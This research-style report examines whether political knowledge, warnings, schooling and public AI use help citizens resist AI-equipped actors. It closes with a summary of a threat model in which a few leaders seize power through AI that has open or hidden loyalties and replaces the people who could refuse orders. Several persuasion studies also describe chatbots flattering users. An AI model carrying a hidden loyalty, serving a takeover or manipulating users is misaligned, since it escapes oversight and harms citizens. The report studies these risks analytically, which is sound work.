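Legislators are more likely to limit surveillance, lobbying or hidden persuasion if voters notice and object. Many people therefore hope that a better-informed public can resist AI-equipped actors. That hope can rest on any of three claims: that informed people are harder to persuade, that warnings or training protect people, or that countries with educated populations are better at keeping democratic control. One claim could be true without the others. A tenant who knows a lot about housing policy might be as easy to persuade as her neighbour and still be more likely to join a tenants' union.

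### Knowledge and resistance to persuasion

People who know more about politics have more reasons to reject a bad argument, but they also hear more arguments. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller pointed out that a message changes someone's opinion only if she both receives it and accepts it:

chance of changing her mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

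Suppose someone who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing an argument and a 50% chance of accepting it if she does. For a casual news reader the figures are 50% and 30%, and for an expert they are 90% and 5%. Their chances of changing their minds are 5%, 15% and 4.5%, so the casual reader is the easiest to influence. Experiments deliver the message to almost everyone, so they test only whether informed people are less likely to accept it.

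Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no sign that more knowledgeable people are harder to influence. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. On each topic, participants either talked to a model for three minutes or gave their opinion without a conversation. Models told to argue for one side were persuasive, while models without such an instruction had no detectable effect. In an analysis planned in advance, the results did not depend on people's interest in politics, the range of news they followed or their familiarity with language models. People moved less when the model argued against their own party, so party loyalty may have made them harder to persuade.

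However, such comparisons could easily miss a modest difference between informed and uninformed people, because the margin of error for a difference between two halves of a sample is twice the margin for the overall effect. Interest and news habits are also imperfect substitutes for a test of what people know.

Lin and colleagues analyzed their Canadian and Polish election experiments with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find those who reacted differently. They gave it 18 or 19 characteristics, including education and political interest. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, where people who trusted it more were easier to persuade. In Poland the most important characteristic was age, and older people were persuaded less. Education wasn't the most important in either country, but it may have played a smaller part. The researchers ran this analysis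 after seeing their main results, so it is better at suggesting explanations than confirming them.

A habit of careful thinking may protect people from influence more than expertise does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. People with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted best, while expertise in the subject didn't predict resistance. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

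The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were also bad at judging the assistant unless someone told them the right answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, but this difference was not reliable.

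These questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. But political questions can be harder still, and voters rarely get quick feedback on them. If a chatbot tells a tenant that a rent cap will halve construction, she may wait years to find out whether it does, and economists may then disagree about the cause of any drop.

Researchers saw similar patterns before people began talking to chatbots. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock re-analysed survey experiments on policy questions and found that different groups usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. If supporters of a rent cap start at 70 on a 100-point scale and opponents at 30, an argument against the cap might move them to 65 and 25, leaving them still 40 points apart. In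 2020, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported that campaign advertisements had small effects in 59 experiments, and that these effects varied little between audiences.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit from giving models personal details about participants, which fits this pattern because the details given to some models included education and political knowledge. The same arguments seem to work on most people, although some people could still be harder to persuade with any argument.

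Knowledge doesn't seem to make people better at persuading others either. *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations* (Combs, 2026) re-analysed two experiments from early 2020 in which Americans discussed politics with a stranger on a messaging app. In one, a Democrat and a Republican argued about immigration or gun control. In the other, two Democrats tried to agree on the candidate most likely to beat Donald Trump. Combs measured influence by how far the partner's opinion moved, and compared it with how influential people thought they had been.

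People who knew more about politics thought they had less influence, but their knowledge made no difference to their actual influence. In general, people could barely tell whether they had changed their partner's mind. No AI took part, and Combs didn't examine whether knowledgeable people were harder to persuade. The finding still matters for the public's side of a contest, because a tenant who knows the rent law well might underestimate her influence and stay out of a debate.

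Knowing the particular arguments a persuader will use may still make people harder to influence. Chatbots moved opinions about Trump and Harris less than opinions about Canadian and Polish candidates, perhaps because people were already familiar with the arguments about Trump and Harris. If so, giving people the arguments and the answers to them in advance might protect them.

### Warnings and training

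Psychologists call this method prebunking or inoculation. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. One group learned why rumours about either non-citizen voters or inaccurate voter rolls were false. The other group got material on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the material. About nine in ten participants received it in a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest received it as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

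Participants rated their belief in the rumours from 0 to 10, and the average at the start was 4.7. After they read the articles, belief rose by about 0.19 points in the unprepared group and fell by about 0.13 in the prepared group. This difference of 0.32 points between the groups had shrunk to 0.20 when the researchers contacted people again after the election. Preparation also reduced belief in rumours that it hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. People therefore seem to have become more sceptical of election rumours in general, instead of just remembering the answers to a few.

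These effects are small compared with the gap between Republicans, who started at an average of 7.0, and Democrats, who started at 2.5. Preparation also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but after the election the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, although only 624 people received an article, too few to detect a small difference. An election office could therefore probably use this method without running a chatbot.

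Prebunking requires someone to predict what people will hear, but a more general warning can describe how the persuader works. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

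The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would take gave them no detectable extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

That is a large benefit for a few sentences of text, but the conditions were favourable. People read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it. They might soon pay as little attention to a notice above every chat as they do to a cookie banner. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a model had changed their minds after a warning that it might try. Orchinik and Rand partly guarded against this in the first experiment by also asking which of two housing organisations should get a $100 donation.

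In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economic policy, and the warnings were about political bias. The strongest warning claimed that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. It worked about equally well whether or not people said they knew much about the topic. Those who saw it wrote more and argued more, rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

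A useful warning would make people resist false claims more than true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only corrections, which ChatGPT was instructed to keep truthful, and Orchinik and Rand tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Neither experiment can therefore show whether warnings help people tell true claims from false ones or only make them harder to persuade.

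Warnings may also work less well when people have little reason to resist. In Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiment, a warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. Shoppers may not mind if a recommendation for a free book is also an advertisement, but they may have more reason to resist an attempt to change their political opinions.

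Learning how AI works may not protect people either. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. Their average attitude to the food rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Among the 556 sceptics, attitudes changed by an additional 0.17 points for each extra point of self-rated knowledge of AI, also on a seven-point scale. They changed by 0.22 points less for each extra point of experience using AI.

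Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI in theory makes people trust it, while using it often shows them its mistakes. The result for knowledge is weak because it was only just statistically significant and disappeared in the full sample, though the result for experience held there. Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, and people who overestimate their knowledge may also overestimate the AI. A larger change in people's views wasn't necessarily a worse outcome, since the scientific evidence supports the safety of these foods, so sceptics who knew more about AI may have learned more from it.

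Someone also has to warn people that a chatbot might manipulate them. A campaign that passes its chatbot off as a person won't do it, and the owner of a popular assistant has little commercial reason to. A law could require a notice on every chatbot, but the notice would also appear on assistants that don't manipulate anyone, and people might learn to ignore it.

### Education and democratic control

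Schooling could help the public organise and so keep control, even if it doesn't make individuals harder to persuade. The economists Edward Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Andrei Shleifer made this argument in *Why Does Democracy Need Education?* (2007). As in Olson's theory, small groups start with an advantage. A dictatorship divides its benefits among a few people, who each have a strong reason to defend it, while a democracy has many more potential supporters, who each gain little from turning out to defend it.

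Schools teach people to communicate and work with others, which makes political activity more rewarding. This applies to a dictator's supporters too, but the democratic side has far more people who might join. Suppose people take part in politics if the reward exceeds their personal cost, and these costs are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 within each group. Without schooling, the reward is $900 for each of the dictator's 10,000 insiders and 50 cents for each of a million citizens, so 9,000 insiders and 500 citizens take part. If schooling adds $10 to everyone's reward, 9,100 insiders and 10,500 citizens take part.

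| | Insiders who take part | Citizens who take part |
|---|---|---|
| Without schooling | 9,000 | 500 |
| With schooling | 9,100 | 10,500 |

The figures are invented, but they show how the same small change for everyone can shift the advantage to the larger group. The theory predicts that education makes democratic revolutions more likely to succeed and coups against democracies less likely to succeed. This prediction depends partly on educated people being good at recruiting each other. Combs's results don't easily fit that assumption, since the more knowledgeable participants were no more influential. However, political knowledge differs from schooling, as does changing a stranger's opinion from bringing a neighbour to a meeting.

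Countries with more schooling are in fact more democratic on average. But Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared showed in *From Education to Democracy?* (2005) that the link disappears within countries over time. They used data from 1965 to 2000 at five-year intervals and estimated an equation of this form:

democracy now = a × democracy five years ago + b × schooling five years ago + country effect + year effect

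The country effect captures everything about a country that stays the same, such as its colonial history, and the year effect captures worldwide trends. Including the country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Sweden and a poor dictatorship, from b, so b reflects only whether countries become more democratic after their schooling has risen unusually fast. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that they do. Historical differences may have led some countries to develop both more schooling and more democracy, without one causing the other.

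Other economists challenged this result. Schooling changes slowly, so 35 years of data contain little change, and errors in the data can hide a real effect. In 2007 Matteo Bobba and Decio Coviello used a statistical method better suited to slow-moving data and again found a positive link. Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg, in *The Democratic Transition* (2014), used data going back to 1870 and found that primary schooling was a strong predictor of later democracy, stronger than income. A longer period captures more change in schooling but also allows more time for other causes to act.

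Studies of individuals avoid some of these problems. *Education as Liberation?* (2016), by Willa Friedman and colleagues, followed up a randomised scholarship programme for girls in Kenya. The programme raised test scores and secondary schooling, and the young women later knew more about politics and were less willing to accept political authority. But they weren't more supportive of democracy or more likely to plan to vote, and they were more inclined to see political violence as legitimate. Kevin Croke and colleagues found in 2016 that additional schooling reduced political participation in Zimbabwe. They argued that educated people were deliberately staying out of elections they considered unfair.

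Governments also decide what schools teach. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new Chinese curriculum that reached different provinces in different years, and reported in 2017 that it moved students' political views towards those the government wanted. More schooling can therefore increase the influence that the government and the public have over each other.

Schooling probably contributes to democratic control in some circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee it. Most research on schooling and democracy is about how countries become democratic, not whether an educated public can keep control when companies and officials have far better AI. The data also come from before anyone had such tools.

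### Whether a large enough lead makes knowledge irrelevant

Differences in knowledge might stop mattering if AI became far more capable than any person. Chess shows how this could happen. Its rating system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A chess player rated 2,000 should score about 95% against one rated 1,500. Against a computer rated 3,600, the stronger player should score about one point in 10,000 games and the weaker player about one in 180,000. The skill that lets the stronger player beat the weaker one makes no practical difference against the computer.

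The contest formula from the start of this report gives a more gradual result. Suppose education doubles the public's productivity from 1 to 2, and both sides put in equal effort.

| Organised side's productivity | Chance that a less educated public prevails | Chance that a more educated public prevails | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 13 |
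| 20 | 5% | 9% | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 1 |

Education still doubles the public's chance in the last row, but only from 1% to 2%. There is no single point at which education stops helping. "Threshold" fits better in contests where small advantages are decisive, because the public's chance then falls towards zero much faster.

Politics differs from chess in ways that favour the public. A chess player has to answer every move, but a voter can close the chat, follow the advice of a union she trusts or refuse to change her vote on the word of a machine. She doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI to do any of this. But she can't opt out of a contest she doesn't know about, such as one over the wording of a bill or the rent that a landlord's software recommends.

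No study directly tests the threshold argument, which predicts that knowledge protects people against weak persuaders but not against strong ones. Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that informed people changed their views as much as others fits this prediction, but Coppock found similarly small differences in experiments without chatbots. Knowledge may therefore never have offered much protection against a one-sided message, in which case AI could not have reduced that protection much.

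Orchinik and Rand's results give some reason to doubt that the public's defences are already failing. Their warnings reduced persuasion by a similar proportion in the experiments with GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5. But the two experiments covered different topics, and the comparison is weak evidence about models much more persuasive than these. Persuasiveness has also risen slowly with model size, with no sign of a sudden jump, although better post-training could speed up the rise.

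The evidence on what people notice is more worrying. People with weaker bargaining agents in Anthropic's market didn't realise that they were getting worse deals, and Jones and colleagues' participants kept following an assistant that was always wrong. Knowledge helps little if people don't realise they need it. But feedback greatly improved participants' judgement without making them any better at physics or logic. Published prices, independent audits and records of past predictions might therefore protect people against a much more capable AI better than more schooling would, provided that the actor using the AI doesn't control this information.

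A direct test would measure what people know, have them face models of very different ability, and check whether the advantage of the better informed shrinks as the models improve. Hackenburg and colleagues' data might allow a first test for persuasion, because it covers models of different sizes and participants with different levels of political knowledge. But the newest models in the data date from early 2025, and the argument is about far more capable systems. Researchers would also need separate tests for bargaining and for spotting harmful changes in a bill, because AI could become far better than people at one of these three tasks before the others.

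## What changes when the public uses AI too

Schooling takes years to raise a population's baseline capacity, but a chatbot can help a tenant with a court form in minutes. That matters most to people who would otherwise have no help. Stanford University (2026) estimates that 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. People also mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages in the conversations it examined were for seeking information, writing or processing documents.

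AI could narrow the gap even if both sides use the same model, because it adds less to work that a professional already does well. Suppose a landlord with a lawyer has a productivity of 10 in the contest formula and a tenant has 1. If both put in equal effort, the tenant has a 9% chance of winning. If AI raises the landlord's productivity to 12 and the tenant's to 4, the tenant's chance rises to 25%. These figures are invented, but researchers have begun to measure the actual gains.

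### Complaints about banks and lenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to financial companies and tracks whether the companies offer relief, such as a refund or a corrected record. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if an AI detector put the likelihood at 99% or more. The share counted as AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. Because the detector flagged so few complaints from before the release, it probably mislabelled few human-written ones.

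Companies offered relief for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those that a person had almost certainly written. But people who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for something that affects AI use without affecting the company's decision. They chose how many households in each person's ZIP code have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. They used these to predict AI use, then estimated the effect of AI use on relief while controlling for the part that the prediction had missed, which could reflect hidden differences between people.

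With this method, using AI raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9). The estimate also controlled for a numerical summary of each complaint's meaning. People who used AI seemed otherwise less likely to succeed, so Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser. The method fails if the two ZIP code facts affect relief other than through AI use. They had no detectable link to relief before ChatGPT, but one could have appeared later.

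The researchers also ran experiments to separate the effect of the writing from the merits of the complaints. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants read a mix of edited and original complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points among both ordinary participants and people who had worked in finance. In another experiment, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, the gain was 0.17 points.

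The money at stake is modest. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* reports an average payout of $1,470, so 6.9 extra successes per 100 complaints would add an average of about $100 per complaint, or less if some of the relief isn't money.

It is unclear whether AI-written complaints will keep their advantage as more people use AI. If clear writing helps a bank's staff recognise a valid claim, everyone can benefit from it. If staff favour polished complaints because they stand out from badly written ones, the advantage will disappear once all complaints are polished. The data end when only about a tenth of complaints were AI-written, too early to tell which explanation is right.

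### Learning about politics

Voters can also use chatbots to check what politicians tell them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults conducted just after the July 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

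The researchers then asked 1,147 people how strongly they believed a set of true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Research increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

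In a second trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or to flatter made no measurable difference. The persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the large persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The trial is therefore weak evidence that an assistant pushing all its users the same way would have no effect.

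American studies also suggest that chatbots help people learn. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that ChatGPT and Google left people about equally well informed about crime rates and vaccine safety. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the state's official guide to the 2024 ballot measures, and gave others the ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident, and less-informed voters found it easier to get information. Chatbots seem to make it easier to become informed, which weakens one of the reasons Olson gave for citizens staying out of politics. However, none of these experiments tested whether better-informed people then won anything politically.

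### Going to court without a lawyer

More Americans are suing without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people represented themselves in about 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases for nearly two decades, and in 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Most of the growth was in simpler cases, such as civil rights complaints, where writing the first document is a large part of the work. There was little growth in fields such as patents.

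Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy are too quick to credit AI for the rise in people going to court without lawyers. One explanation it offers is rising household debt, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. Debt can't explain most of the rise, because the rise came from people bringing cases, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The paper's other explanation fits better. When federal agencies stop enforcing consumer and civil rights law, people have to sue for themselves. AI and weaker enforcement could both have contributed, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

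*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints by people without lawyers in civil rights and certain other federal cases to see how AI-written ones fare. The study flagged those with unusually even sentences, varied vocabulary and words that AI models favour. The table covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that didn't use a standard court form.

| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
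|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff appears in the data for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended at an early stage | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but won less often, although the difference could easily be due to chance. AI may have encouraged people to bring cases that a lawyer would have advised them to drop. It may also have helped people with decent cases get further than they would have on their own. The comparison can't separate these effects, and many recent cases are still open.

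Win rates also don't measure the full benefit. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes barely changed as the number of cases grew, but settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If AI brought in the extra plaintiffs, it helped more people get settlements even without improving anyone's odds.

There is less evidence from eviction cases, where the tenant is usually the defendant. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* describes how Lynn White lost an eviction trial and then won her appeal with help from ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. But a Missouri court fined a man $10,000 for citing cases that AI had invented, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*.

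An Arizona trial gives reason for caution about online legal self-help. Researchers sent tenants a link to a website that explained possible defences and filled in court forms. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* reports that the link didn't improve attendance or outcomes overall, and that it made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive an order to give up their homes. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles Superior Court plan to test AI that checks tenants' documents for errors, which should provide better evidence.

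### Who uses AI and who gains from it

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults, and roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over, never use a chatbot. Fewer than a third of non-users said that not knowing how was a major reason, but most said that a lack of interest was, so cheaper access alone won't persuade them.

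Education makes a large difference to who uses AI. In 2025 Pew found that 18% of adults who hadn't studied beyond high school had ever used ChatGPT, compared with about half of college graduates. The gap may be smaller for generative AI as a whole. Digital Applied (2026) cites a Brookings analysis from the same year, which found that 57% of adults and 67% of graduates had used it for personal purposes.

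Court records give a rough idea of the role of income. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they were poor fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Given the growth in cases, this implies that only about a quarter of the additional plaintiffs had a waiver.

The differences between countries are larger. In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. It averaged 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection.

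Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee equal benefits. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (2026), Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues offered 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website to help them appeal their property tax assessments. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a chatbot. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

The increase was smaller among homeowners who had less education, owned cheaper homes or belonged to an ethnic minority. These differences were imprecisely estimated, and *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* treats them as suggestive, but they fit poorly with the idea that AI is an equaliser. One possible explanation is that the bank complaints mainly needed better writing, which a chatbot can supply by itself, whereas the tax appeals required people to judge which evidence would help them.

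### Whether reliance weakens people's own skills

If a tenant lets AI write every letter, she may get worse at noticing when a letter is wrong. The strongest evidence of such a loss comes from a study of mathematics students, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025). It compared nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who practised with GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with only their books and notes.

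During practice, students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In exams without AI, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. Many in the plain GPT-4 group had asked it for the answers. The experiment covered four sessions, each with an exam soon afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the harm lasts or whether it would affect adults.

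A much-publicised experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from an essay they had just written. But only 18 people returned for the session in which the researchers switched their tools, and the weaker connectivity may only mean that the task took less effort.

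Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), surveyed 319 people about how they used AI at work. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people may misjudge how hard they think, and checking less is reasonable when the AI is good at the task.

AI can also teach. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

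Together, these studies suggest that people learn less when AI gives them the answer than when it makes them work it out, though none tested the skills a citizen needs, such as spotting an unfair clause in a lease. A tenant who wants to win one dispute may sensibly prefer to be given the answer. But she will be worse off if her assistant later becomes expensive or unreliable and she can no longer manage without it.

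### How officials respond when everyone can file more

AI makes it easier to write to a court or an agency, but someone still has to read each submission. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases without lawyers were producing 158% more docket entries, including filings, orders and hearings, per federal court in their first 180 days than before AI. Lawyers were filing more too. Cases weren't taking longer yet, but Congress fixes the number of judges, and current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, so delays seem likely if filings keep growing.

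When people use AI to file lawsuits, their opponents have to spend money responding. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm that counted 49% more employment lawsuits filed without lawyers in 2025. An employer facing a $30,000 legal bill may offer $10,000 to end even a weak case. This shifts power towards people who sue, including some whose cases have little merit.

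Courts could deter weak cases by raising the federal filing fee, currently $405, but unless they also waived it generously, they would keep out the people AI was supposed to help. They could instead cap the number of cases each person can file. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited scientists to six grant applications a year after some had used AI to submit dozens. A cap treats rich and poor alike, but it doesn't suit courts, since a person may have several genuine grievances.

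Automated screening is a third possibility. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or even to a new court that sorts them mostly with AI. According to Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Brazil's courts already use AI to sort cases and have since received more cases written with AI. Screening could also penalise people unfairly. Georgetown points to research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, who may need help most. Shin and colleagues recommend that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, and that the CFPB build writing assistance into its own complaint form.

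A government can also stop listening to complaints. According to Georgetown, the Trump administration has gutted the CFPB's complaint programme. Better-written complaints help much less if nobody passes them on or checks the company's answers.

### Whose side the assistant is on

A lawyer who represents a tenant generally can't also represent her landlord in the same dispute. An AI company can serve both, and it may earn far more from the landlord. It may also want to sell advertising, avoid lawsuits or please the government. The tenant's assistant acts for her, but the company that built it has other interests and can change it at any time.

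People who use an AI assistant may not notice when its behaviour changes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People spotted the problem within hours because the answers were so strange. A subtler change, such as an assistant becoming less willing to suggest suing a landlord, would be harder to spot because each tenant would see only her own conversation.

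One proposal is a legal duty of loyalty. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies that hold people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Such a duty could forbid a company that provides an AI assistant from taking secret payments for recommendations or favouring its own interests when it advises a user. It would apply even if the user had accepted the company's terms.

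Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the behaviour the new duty to users would forbid. They also feared the new duty would make the largest companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from breaking them up. The first objection is less serious if a statute imposes the duty, because shareholders can't require a company to break the law. Enforcement is a bigger problem. A court would need evidence that the company had steered its users, and only an auditor with access to many conversations and the model's instructions could provide it. The duty also needs limits, or a loyal assistant would have to help a client flood an agency with fake comments.

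Publicly owned models would remove the profit motive. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders list public alternatives among the ways democracies can resist the largest AI companies. But governments have their own interests. A tenant might hesitate to ask a state-run assistant how to sue the state, and a new government could change the assistant's instructions or cut its budget. An independent board, like those of some public broadcasters, would do more to prevent political changes to the instructions than to prevent budget cuts. Apertus was also well behind the frontier models of its time, and people may not use a public assistant that gives worse advice.

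Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because their maker can't alter a copy that someone has downloaded. The best are only about three to seven months behind the leading public models, and a tenants' union could run one for its members. But the maker's choices remain in the weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown even when people ran it on their own computers. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions, which shows that others can correct an open model, but users of the corrected version have to trust Perplexity. Most users reach the largest open models through hosting companies, which can add hidden instructions, so a duty of loyalty would have to cover those companies too.

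## Arguments that AI could end democratic control, and the replies

A legal duty of loyalty helps a tenant only if courts can enforce it and the government obeys the courts. There are four arguments that AI could take this protection away, either because someone seizes power or because elections and laws gradually stop making a difference. Most concern AI that can do nearly all the work people do, which nobody has built yet.

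### Rulers who no longer need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out decisions and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. The argument has three premises:

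1. Nobody can seize or keep power today without the cooperation of many people.
2. AI will become able to replace those people, including soldiers.
3. A few leaders could gain control of this AI through open loyalty, hidden loyalty or exclusive access.

They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first premise matters. Suppose 100 people would have to help carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning a journalist. If they decide independently:

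chance that nobody objects = 0.95^100 = 0.6%

With ten people, the chance that no one refuses rises to 60%, and with three it rises to 86%. Real people watch each other before they decide, so the true figures would differ, but replacing a person with a machine removes one chance of a refusal.

Open loyalty could arise without any plot. For example, a military might train its systems to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while helping someone else. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, partly because doing so would take a lot of technical work. If AI takes over that work, fewer colleagues will be there to notice. With exclusive access, a few executives or officials would keep the strongest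 models for themselves.

Competition among developers is the best reply to the worry about exclusive access. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities, because others could keep it in check. In late 2026, the leading companies' public models were similarly capable, and open-weight models were only months behind.

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI research sped up. If research moved ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the recent pace. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a head of state, who can buy from all of them, as the Defense Department's quick deal with OpenAI showed.

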